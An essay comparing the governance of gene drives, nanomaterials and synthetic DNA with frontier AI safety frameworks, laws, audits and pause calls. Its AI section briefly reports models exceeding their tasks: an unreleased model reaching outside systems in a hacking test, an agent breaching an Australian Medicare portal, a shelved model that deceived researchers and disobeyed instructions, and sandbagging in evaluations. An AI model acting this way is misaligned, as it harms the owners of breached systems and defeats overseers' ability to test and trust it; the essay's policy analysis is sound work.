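Engineered mosquitoes without gene drives better show how much the host country matters, because some are ready to use. The British company Oxitec makes males whose daughters die young, and releasing them cut local populations of the mosquito that carries dengue by about 80% in a Cayman Islands trial and 95% in a Brazilian one. In *Mosquitoes are a choice*, a September 2026 essay in favour of the technology, Rosen complains that it has been in "regulatory limbo" since the company first sought American approval in 2010. Djibouti, which has a serious malaria problem, let Oxitec start releasing an engineered version of the malaria mosquito in 2024. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces research there to inform larger studies.

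Target Malaria had no gene drive ready for Burkina Faso when the government stopped the project, so national politics has not yet been the main obstacle to a release. It could become the main obstacle once a drive is ready. The project can no longer work in the country where it had released modified mosquitoes, and researchers elsewhere now know that a government can withdraw approval within weeks.

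## Competing explanations for the absence of disaster

No engineered gene drive has spread through a wild population, nobody is known to have started an epidemic with made-to-order DNA, and no nanomaterial has killed people on anything like the scale of asbestos. People who worked on these technologies disagree about why. Some credit early governance. Others think the technology fell short of the forecasts, that the hazards were ordinary and regulators handled them late, or that some harm went unmeasured. Most of the argument is about nanotechnology.

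### Early governance

In the early 2000s, many people in nanotechnology feared that the public would turn against it as they had against genetically modified crops. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley made the case for governance in a 2023 article in The Conversation, arguing that the field did well because it consulted widely and early, including with people who knew little about the science but could judge what it might mean for them. They say this led to partnerships between interest groups, agreed technical standards, and work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which "laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive".

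Success here mostly means public trust and a growing industry, which is not the same as preventing injuries. The public accepted asbestos for decades.

If wide consultation prevents a backlash, opposition should be weakest where there was most consultation. France does not fit this well. Its government commissioned a national debate on nanotechnology, with 17 public meetings planned for 2009 and 2010, but protesters disrupted several and the organisers had to cancel some. Most Americans never heard enough about nanotechnology to take sides. Genetically modified crops may also be a poor comparison, since people ate the crops, whereas many nanomaterials reached them inside tyres, phones and paint.

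The technical cooperation is easier to defend. The OECD set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006 and had adapted its standard inhalation tests to them by 2018, according to *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review by European Commission and OECD staff and an American consultancy. A laboratory in one member country can now run a test that regulators in the others will accept. But adapting the tests took 12 years, so they were not ready early.

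### Technology that fell short

Another view is that governance had little to prevent. No one has built an assembler or proposed a gene drive release, so the rules for both remain untested. According to the essay *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, the word "nanotechnology" "got hijacked" to fund materials research. If so, much of the governance concerned a different technology from the one that had caused the alarm.

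If disaster has been absent because the technology is still immature, countries with lax rules should have been as free of disasters as countries with strict ones, and the danger should grow as the technology matures. Countries without DNA screening rules have not had an attack with synthetic DNA either. This is weak evidence, because an attacker can order DNA from abroad and very few people have tried to make biological weapons.

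The view fits nanomaterials less well. Roco (2023), whose earlier report forecast a trillion-dollar market, estimates that worldwide sales of products that need nanotechnology to be competitive were about $3 trillion in 2020. But sales are a poor measure of risk, because some of these products, such as computer chips, don't expose their owners to dust.

Loose carbon nanotubes, which prompted the comparison with asbestos, were scarce. *Nanotechnology*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, cites estimates of world production of about 900 tonnes in 2003 and 65 tonnes in 2006. These estimates can hardly both be right, but either is tiny compared with the nearly five million tonnes of asbestos mined each year in the late 1970s. Battery makers have since raised demand for nanotubes to thousands of tonnes a year, so the test of whether they cause harm at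 scale may have only just begun.

### Ordinary hazards and slow regulators

The 2013 chapter belongs to *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes on why governments often act so long after the first evidence of a hazard. Hansen and colleagues trace the first warnings about manufactured nanoparticles to 1990, when experiments found that titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide particles 20 to 30 nanometres across inflamed rats' lungs much more than larger particles did. Twenty years later, many governments were still calling for more research instead of acting, which Hansen and colleagues describe as paralysis by analysis. The delay was not unusual, and they cite a 1977 study of 45 alarms about technologies in which institutions took one or two decades on average to deal with the problem.

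The law was part of the trouble. The EPA had to show that a material might pose an unreasonable risk before it could require the tests that would reveal the risk. In Europe, some companies treated carbon nanotubes as a new substance, while others, including Bayer and Arkema, treated them as ordinary graphite. The American programme that promoted nanotechnology also coordinated research on its dangers, and a scientist from the campaign group Environmental Defense told Congress this was a conflict of interest.

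Maynard co-wrote this criticism ten years before his more favourable account. The two are partly compatible, since the 2013 chapter accepts that people discussed the risks of nanotechnology unusually early, and the 2023 article is largely about public trust. But early discussion didn't lead most governments to act early.

Bosso reached a similar view in his 2016 retrospective on the "decade of nano". He argued that because the problems were familiar, regulators did not need proof that nanoparticles were uniquely dangerous before limiting exposure. In his account, the obstacle was American law from the 1970s, which had let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without systematic testing. He thought fundamental reform was unlikely without a crisis of public confidence, such as the one over mad cow disease.

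Congress did amend the chemicals law in 2016 without any such crisis, just as Bosso was finishing his paper. He considered the changes fairly modest and thought it would take years to judge them. Under the amended law, the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos in March 2024, 33 years after a court overturned most of its earlier asbestos ban.

Bosso also credits the decade's public funding with leaving behind a loose network of researchers who understand the risks of new technologies and don't depend on industry. He calls this "no trivial legacy", although it is hard to measure.

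If the hazards were ordinary, any illnesses should be the familiar diseases of dusty jobs, and companies should have changed their practices mostly after binding rules, not after codes or public debates. The history of carbon nanotubes fits this well, except that no illness has been confirmed. The explanation is much less useful for engineered viruses and gene drives, where regulators had no comparable experience.

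### Harm that nobody measured

Critics of voluntary governance warn that the absence of recorded harm means little if nobody has looked for it. Hansen and colleagues complained that regulators had only a limited idea of how much of each material companies made, and two estimates of nanotube production differ about 14-fold. Hansen and colleagues also listed the lack of studies of disease among exposed people as a critical gap. Hansen and Gee (2014) surveyed articles in 78 environmental, health and safety journals and found that most research concerned well-known chemicals rather than new ones.

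Some of these gaps remain. *25 years of research and regulation* lists only four published long-term inhalation studies of nanotubes that meet OECD standards, covering just three materials. It could not find the standard tests on fish, invertebrates and algae for any nanotube. Researchers can model how much nanomaterial ends up in rivers and soil, but nobody has properly checked the models against field measurements.

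A serious problem could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose 10,000 people worked with nanotubes and ten got lung cancer as a result. At the usual American rate of roughly 6%, about 600 would get lung cancer anyway, so ten more would be almost impossible to notice.

One explanation is that harm has occurred but gone unmeasured. If so, reports of harm should increase as monitoring improves, even if production doesn't. But unmeasured harm can't explain why there has been no catastrophe, because a new epidemic or the collapse of a mosquito species would be hard to miss. Supporters of this explanation should also say what would prove them wrong. For nanotubes, a good test would be a study that follows thousands of exposed workers for 40 years. Finding no more mesotheliomas than usual would count against the explanation, because the disease is rare enough for extra cases to stand out.

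### The cost of precaution

Some critics think there was too much governance. Carbon nanotubes in electric car batteries are probably their best example. In 2022 the EPA allowed some new nanotubes for this use only if every manufacturing process was enclosed, so that none escaped into workplace air. According to *25 years of research and regulation*, the agency acted on an estimate of 2.0 to 6.8 extra cancers per million people, above the threshold of one per million. Even at the higher rate, the expected number of extra cancers among 10,000 exposed workers would be less than 0.1.

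The estimate may also have been too high, because the EPA based it on MWCNT-7, the most potent nanotube anyone had tested in this way. The agency had little other data to use, since many companies consider inhalation studies unaffordable. The reviewers call the required controls costly but give no figure.

Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009) estimated in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* that testing every nanomaterial then on the American market would cost from $249 million, if most were safe enough for simple tests, to $1.18 billion, if all needed long animal studies. Nanowerk (2009) reported that the researchers had gathered data on 329 companies. At plausible rates of company spending, thorough testing would take 34 to 53 years.

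Choi and colleagues concluded that regulators should test in stages. Even their higher figure is below the $1.7 billion that the US government spent on nanotechnology research in 2010. The long wait therefore depends on assuming that companies would pay and spend only a small part of their research budgets on safety. Small companies might struggle most with the cost, but Legal Planet's *Getting serious about toxicity testing* (2009) mentions a small entrepreneur who strongly supported testing requirements, noting that large companies often hand their nanomaterial development to smaller ones.

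None of these figures measures delayed benefits, such as a better battery or drug that reached people years late because of a rule. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for nanotechnology, so anyone who claims that governance did more harm than good has no total for either.

Critics also argue more broadly that precaution produces many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and found only four to be false alarms, including the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was too uncertain to tell. However, they counted a case as a false alarm only if scientists were highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. An expensive rule against a real but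 tiny risk would not count, and the rule on battery nanotubes may be one of these.

Governance can also waste attention. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished people had worried less about the "ology" and more about which risks were real, and who said, "We probably lost ten years because of this."

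### How little the absence proves

Nobody can rerun the past 25 years without the codes, registers and rules. There are only a few technologies to compare, and some diseases take decades to appear. A catastrophe may also have been unlikely whatever anyone did, in which case its absence fits every explanation almost equally well.

To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose exactly one of five explanations is true and each starts with a 20% chance. The fifth is that the danger was real, governance did nothing and the world was lucky.

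| Explanation | Starting chance | Chance of no visible catastrophe if true | Chance after 25 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance worked | 20% | 99% | 21.0% |
| The technology fell short | 20% | 99% | 21.0% |
| The hazards were ordinary | 20% | 98% | 20.8% |
| Harm went unmeasured | 20% | 95% | 20.2% |
| Luck | 20% | 80% | 17.0% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two percentages in its row, divided by the sum of those products for all five rows (0.942). The years without a catastrophe raise the chance that governance worked by only one percentage point. Even if the world had only a 20% chance of avoiding catastrophe by luck, the chance that governance worked would rise only to 24%, because the other explanations would become more likely by almost as much.

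A good comparison can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a study found that factories under an early code had cut their dust more than similar factories without one. If that result were 60% likely when governance worked and 15% likely when it didn't, the same 20% starting probability that governance worked would rise to 50%.

### Better comparisons

Comparing the same firm under two different rules is especially useful because its size, products and general caution stay roughly the same. The EU's ban on titanium dioxide in food applied fully from August 2022, but the United States had no such ban, and Mars kept the additive in its American Skittles until the end of 2024. The ban therefore changed what Mars sold in the EU more than two years before the company made the same change in the United States.

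Similar comparisons are possible elsewhere. Hansen and colleagues note that in January 2011 Australia removed several exemptions for small amounts of new nanoscale chemicals, so researchers could compare what the same companies filed before and after. A company that handles long, thick nanotubes in both Europe and America now has to treat them as a presumed carcinogen only in its European plants. Air samples from both sets of plants would show whether the stricter duties reduce exposure, if someone had also taken samples before May 2026.

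Investigators could send the same disguised test orders to the same synthetic DNA suppliers before and after October 2027, when the new American funding condition takes full effect. They would need to send the first batch soon, because suppliers that want to be on the public list will start changing their systems well before the deadline.

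## What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, companies, governments and campaigners have tried to manage its risks with most of the tools earlier used for nanotechnology and synthetic biology, including codes, reporting rules and calls for a halt. The AI record is only a few years long, but parts of it are easier to check because researchers have scored the companies' promises one by one, which nobody seems to have done for the nanotechnology codes.

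### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

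*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

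The 17% is probably too low, because companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they may already have been doing most of what they committed to. The White House had created no means of monitoring the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done, partly to show whether anything changed.

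The next set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed there, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the extreme case they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text. By November 2025 eight of the 20 had not published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices. (METR is an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

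Twelve out of 20 is still much better than the result for the European nanotechnology code, and the timing suggests that the summit made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, which inspired the Seoul text, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. They had promised to publish by the follow-up summit in Paris that year, and several would probably not have written a framework so soon without that promise. But publishing a framework is only adoption, and doesn't show that a company handles its models differently.

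### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject does not fully explain the low scores.

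The texts are weakest on the questions outsiders would most want answered clearly. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the promises to pause contain phrases such as "may consider", and managers make the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets the company's leadership reject its internal safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Stelling and colleagues stress that they judged documents, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text.

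In September 2023 Anthropic introduced the first of these frameworks, with AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes. The biosafety levels were influenced by the containment rules that followed Asilomar. Level 1 of Anthropic's scale was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and level 3 covered those that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards.

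Two things that make biosafety levels work were missing when Anthropic adapted them for AI. A laboratory usually knows which microbe is in its freezer and can look up the right level, whereas an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. And a laboratory that ignores the rules can lose its grants, but nobody could withhold money from Anthropic for breaking its own policy.

Testing frontier AI for biological risk has turned out to be a serious problem. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, whereas nanotubes stayed the same during the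 years it took to study them in rats.

The framework seems to have changed some of Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company turned on its level 3 safeguards, including software that blocks requests and answers about biological and chemical weapons. It says the policy led it to develop them. This is the company's own account, like DuPont's account of its decision on iron nanoparticles, and a cautious company might have built the filters anyway. Still, Anthropic had written down the rule before it made the decision, and most of the nanotechnology codes have no such record.

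### How the frameworks changed

Companies can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever they like. Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The Decoder adds that any such relaxation must not increase the overall risk.

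Stelling and colleagues tracked two other revisions that year. Between February and August, xAI dropped its commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced one numerical threshold, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates". Neither company clearly explained its changes.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause. It also moved its most demanding future security standard, which was meant to protect against theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did explain its retreat. An executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company instead promised a public list of non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three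 to six months.

Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research centre GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it changed the policy, and that the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar safeguards. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger burdensome duties. They prefer honesty about limits to a promise that nobody would keep. But a real pause would have been a strong signal that the danger was serious, and they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse.

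Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. That last view goes too far, given the filters. But it seems the pause promise never constrained anyone, because the company withdrew it before having to act on it. Among DNA suppliers, competitors' better practice helped persuade two large manufacturers to give up a cheaper screening plan in 2009, whereas AI companies have cited their competitors as a reason to promise less.

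Some changes have made safety rules stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. OpenAI tightened its controls and added monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power on the work it covers. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the monitored process stops. The change of plan was expensive, but an accident prompted it. OpenAI acknowledged that its original framework was out of date for models with such hacking abilities.

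### From promises to law

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues warned in *Good governance as a response to discontents?* (2021) that ethics codes might take the place of law. They examined 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found enthusiasm for codes and caution about regulation. Officials objected that AI was too uncertain or too poorly defined to regulate, but hardly ever raised the same objections to codes. Some critics cited in the paper suspected companies of promoting ethics to put off binding rules.

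Events have not quite borne out this worry. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first one. Makers of the riskiest general models are also expected to have frameworks under the European Union's AI Act. By contrast, suppliers of made-to-order DNA wrote their codes in 2009, and Congress still hasn't made screening compulsory. The early AI frameworks gave legislators something to copy, which Anthropic counts among its policy's successes. The worry looks better founded at the federal level, where Anthropic itself says safety discussions have yet to gain much traction.

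New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). For a company just above the revenue line, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Commission's proposed law on DNA screening would allow fines of up to 5%.

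A law that holds companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, alongside its voluntary framework (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the voluntary one covers practices beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has also separated its legal and voluntary documents. This is sensible legal drafting, but it may leave the most ambitious promises in the document with the least legal force.

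### Reporting accidents

Under the nanomaterial registers, companies reported what they made. Reports of what has gone wrong are more useful for preventing harm, and the new American state laws require them from AI companies. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours.

An Australian case shows why reporting deadlines matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

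The American laws might not have helped. They require companies to report to state officials, not to the owner of the system that a model has entered. California's definition of a critical incident also depends mostly on death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so it may not cover a breach with minor effects. The EPA's compulsory rule on nanomaterials drew few reports partly because of its exemptions, and a narrow definition could similarly limit reports of AI incidents. Requiring companies to tell the victim within days would have dealt with the Australian problem more directly.

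AI companies have volunteered more about their failures than nanomaterial companies did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during tests, eWeek reports. But outsiders can't tell how many cases the companies have left out. The EPA could estimate that it had missed about 90% of nanomaterials because suppliers advertised them, whereas companies don't advertise accidents. From 2027, California must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it. The summary will provide a count, but it won't show what share of incidents companies reported.

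### Outside evaluators

Most nanotechnology codes had no auditor, but frontier AI is starting to get some. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026). *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. As recently as the 2025 scoring, none of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

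METR's evaluators depend on being invited, as the social scientists in nanotechnology laboratories did, so the companies that invite them may be more open to questions than most. But METR's job is to reach a judgement, and it can publish one that the company dislikes.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind. These developers won't be able to avoid outside scrutiny simply by not inviting it. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors examine. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's earlier framework covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept anyone safe, so a company with a weak framework could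 pass that kind of review every year.

Stelling and colleagues mention another problem with AI, that a model might conceal a dangerous capability during a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". Toxicologists never had this problem, because a nanotube behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

### Calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Vermeer writes that even many of the people who wrote and signed the letter ignored it. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, launched xAI in July 2023.

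The institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. These conditions are clearer than the ones ETC Group set for nanomaterials in 2002, but nobody has said how to measure consensus or support. No government has adopted the ban. Neither this appeal nor the institute's earlier one had the developers' agreement or a funder who could make them stop.

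Vermeer's account of gene editing gives another reason for caution. The pause before Asilomar held among a small group of biologists discussing a narrow safety question. In 2015 scientists also asked for a halt to editing human embryos that would be brought to birth, but that debate involved more people, more money and deeper ethical disagreement. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known of the work and not stopped it. AI looks much more like the embryo-editing case than the Asilomar one.

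A single company can still decide to hold something back. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. The release had been due in October. Gangwar (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which says that the model disobeyed instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

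This is good evidence of a changed plan, since OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. But a safety rule may not have been the only reason, because a model that disobeys its users is also a poor product, and OpenAI had released three other models that month. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well, but that could also help someone make a weapon.

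Britain wants governments to agree on limits together. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain will pursue the compact through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. One advantage of the G20 over the CBD is that its members include both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. But the G20 also works by consensus, which led to loosely worded decisions at the CBD, and it can't enforce what it agrees.

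### Lessons drawn from other technologies

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that physical things are much easier to control than knowledge or software. For example, the American government treated strong encryption products as munitions for about two decades and restricted their export. Determined foreigners still got them, American companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for years. Model weights are also files, and Vermeer advises against any policy that depends heavily on stopping their spread.

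Vermeer treats genetic engineering as having no military use and sets aside synthetic biology, which is probably the closest precedent for AI. Like an AI model, a DNA sequence is a file, but someone has to turn it into a physical product before it can hurt anyone, and regulators can monitor that step.

A rule that covers one group of users can leave the rest of the market untouched, as with DNA buyers who have no federal grant. Issues in Science and Technology includes another example among its precedents, the polygraph, or lie detector. American courts kept its results out of most trials because scientists did not trust it. Employers used it anyway, and by 1983 an official estimate put the number of tests outside the federal government at more than a million a year, mostly for hiring.

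Ulnicane and colleagues draw six lessons from research on emerging technologies. They recommend involving civil society as well as companies, giving the state a more active role, aiming at social needs and not just growth, cooperating across borders, learning from the older field of computer ethics, and adopting "responsible innovation". Most of these lessons come from work on how governance should function, not from tests of whether it did. The nanotechnology record supports the advice about the state fairly well. It supports responsible innovation less, since the recorded practical changes were small. Maynard and Dudley's case for early consultation has the same weakness.

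Others use history to argue that restraint is possible. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held a technology back, because abandoned projects are easy to forget. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists examples including human cloning and gene drives. These examples are a useful answer to the claim that technology can't be stopped, but gene drives are a weaker example than they seem because unfinished science explains much of the delay.

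Some people think the comparisons mislead. Ulnicane and colleagues quote a 2016 European Parliament document which argued that AI would break with the past so sharply that not even the internet could serve as a starting point. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, expect its effects to take decades, and reject policies modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. The two objections can't both be right, but each is a good reason not to pick a precedent because it suits a conclusion already reached. The history of nanotubes and gene drives can't settle how dangerous AI is, but it is better evidence of how companies and officials behave when they don't know how dangerous a technology is.

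### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

That behaviour has been similar so far. Developers know far more about their products than regulators do, as the nanomaterial companies did. The worst harms are uncertain, and both companies and countries fear falling behind. The differences mostly make AI harder to govern:

- **Speed:** Europe took 18 years to go from the first alarming experiment on nanotubes to a binding cancer label. Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in 19 weeks, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).
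- **Private money:** After Asilomar the NIH could enforce its guidelines because academic biologists needed its grants. Frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers.
- **Copying:** A laboratory can destroy its mosquitoes, as the team in Burkina Faso did. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.
- **General use:** The EPA could exempt nanotubes fixed in solid plastic and concentrate on loose dust. The same AI model can write a school timetable or help with an attack, so regulators can't separate safe products from dangerous ones so easily.
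- **Commercial stakes:** No voluntary halt in the earlier record lasted against a large commercial interest, and AI has some of the world's richest companies behind it.

Regulators can test rules for AI agents, which already exist, as nobody could for molecular assemblers. Some agents have already broken into systems they were not supposed to enter, and regulators can learn from such accidents while most of them are still small. Alfred Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics applies better to detailed rules for superintelligence than to rules for these agents.

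The loss of grant conditions matters most where nothing replaces them. The best substitute in the earlier record was control over which products could be sold, which let the EPA demand respirators before a company could sell a new nanotube. The laws in California and New York don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. China has required a security assessment of public chatbots since 2023, but mainly to control their output.

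### Are advanced chips a chokepoint?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. This supply chain is much more concentrated than the DNA trade, which has more than 700 suppliers. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, tightening the rules at some times and loosening them at others.

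A DNA supplier can check what a customer wants made, but a chip seller can check only the customer, because the same chip could be used to forecast the weather or to train a model that finds security flaws. Companies that rent out computing power know more, since they can see roughly how much a customer uses and for how long, but even they can't easily tell what a model will be able to do.

The chokepoint also stops working once a trained model is copied. Every vial of DNA has to come from a supplier or a synthesizer, but a model needs a huge data centre only for training, and running a copy takes far fewer chips.

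How long the chokepoint will last depends largely on how fast training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the computing power needed would fall about 180-fold in five years. Even if chips didn't improve, a model that takes 100,000 of them to train today would then take about 550, which many companies and universities could afford.

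So control over chips can probably delay the spread of each new capability by a few years, which helps if people use the time to prepare. It can work for longer at the frontier, because the newest models will still need the biggest data centres. Laws that define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, as California's does, will miss increasingly capable models as training takes less computing power. For biological misuse, the older chokepoint of DNA synthesis may last longer, because an AI system can design a sequence but someone still has to make the DNA. So the AI executives' support in June 2026 for compulsory screening was more than a way to pass on the burden.

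### Which conditions for success are present

The earlier cases suggest what each mechanism needs in order to change what people do:

| Mechanism | What helped it to work before | Position in frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes and frameworks | Few companies | Present |
| | Low cost of complying | Absent for the strictest safeguards |
| | A reputation that all the companies share | Unknown |
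| Reporting | A legal duty | Present in California, and in New York from January |
| | Few exemptions, and someone who checks | Exemptions look broad; checking unknown |
| Audit | A right of access that the company can't withdraw | Absent until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 |
| | Tests that reveal the hazard | Unknown, and weak for biology |
| Funding conditions | Dependence on public money | Absent |
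| Approval before sale | A regulator that can refuse | Absent in the American state laws |
| Voluntary halts | A small group able to stop | Present |
| | Willingness to stop, and a clear end point | Willingness absent, except for single models or training runs |
| International agreement | All the main countries taking part | Possible through the G20 |
| | Wording precise enough to check | Unknown |
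| Chokepoint | Few suppliers | Present for advanced chips |
| | Suppliers who can see what an order is for | Absent for chip sellers, partial for data centres |

The cost of safeguards may be the least obvious problem that carries over. Anthropic could afford its level 3 safeguards alone, but it cites a RAND report saying that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. DNA suppliers had the same trouble on a smaller scale as their prices fell. In both industries, the companies that had spent the most on safeguards came to argue that they couldn't go much further unless their competitors had to do the same.
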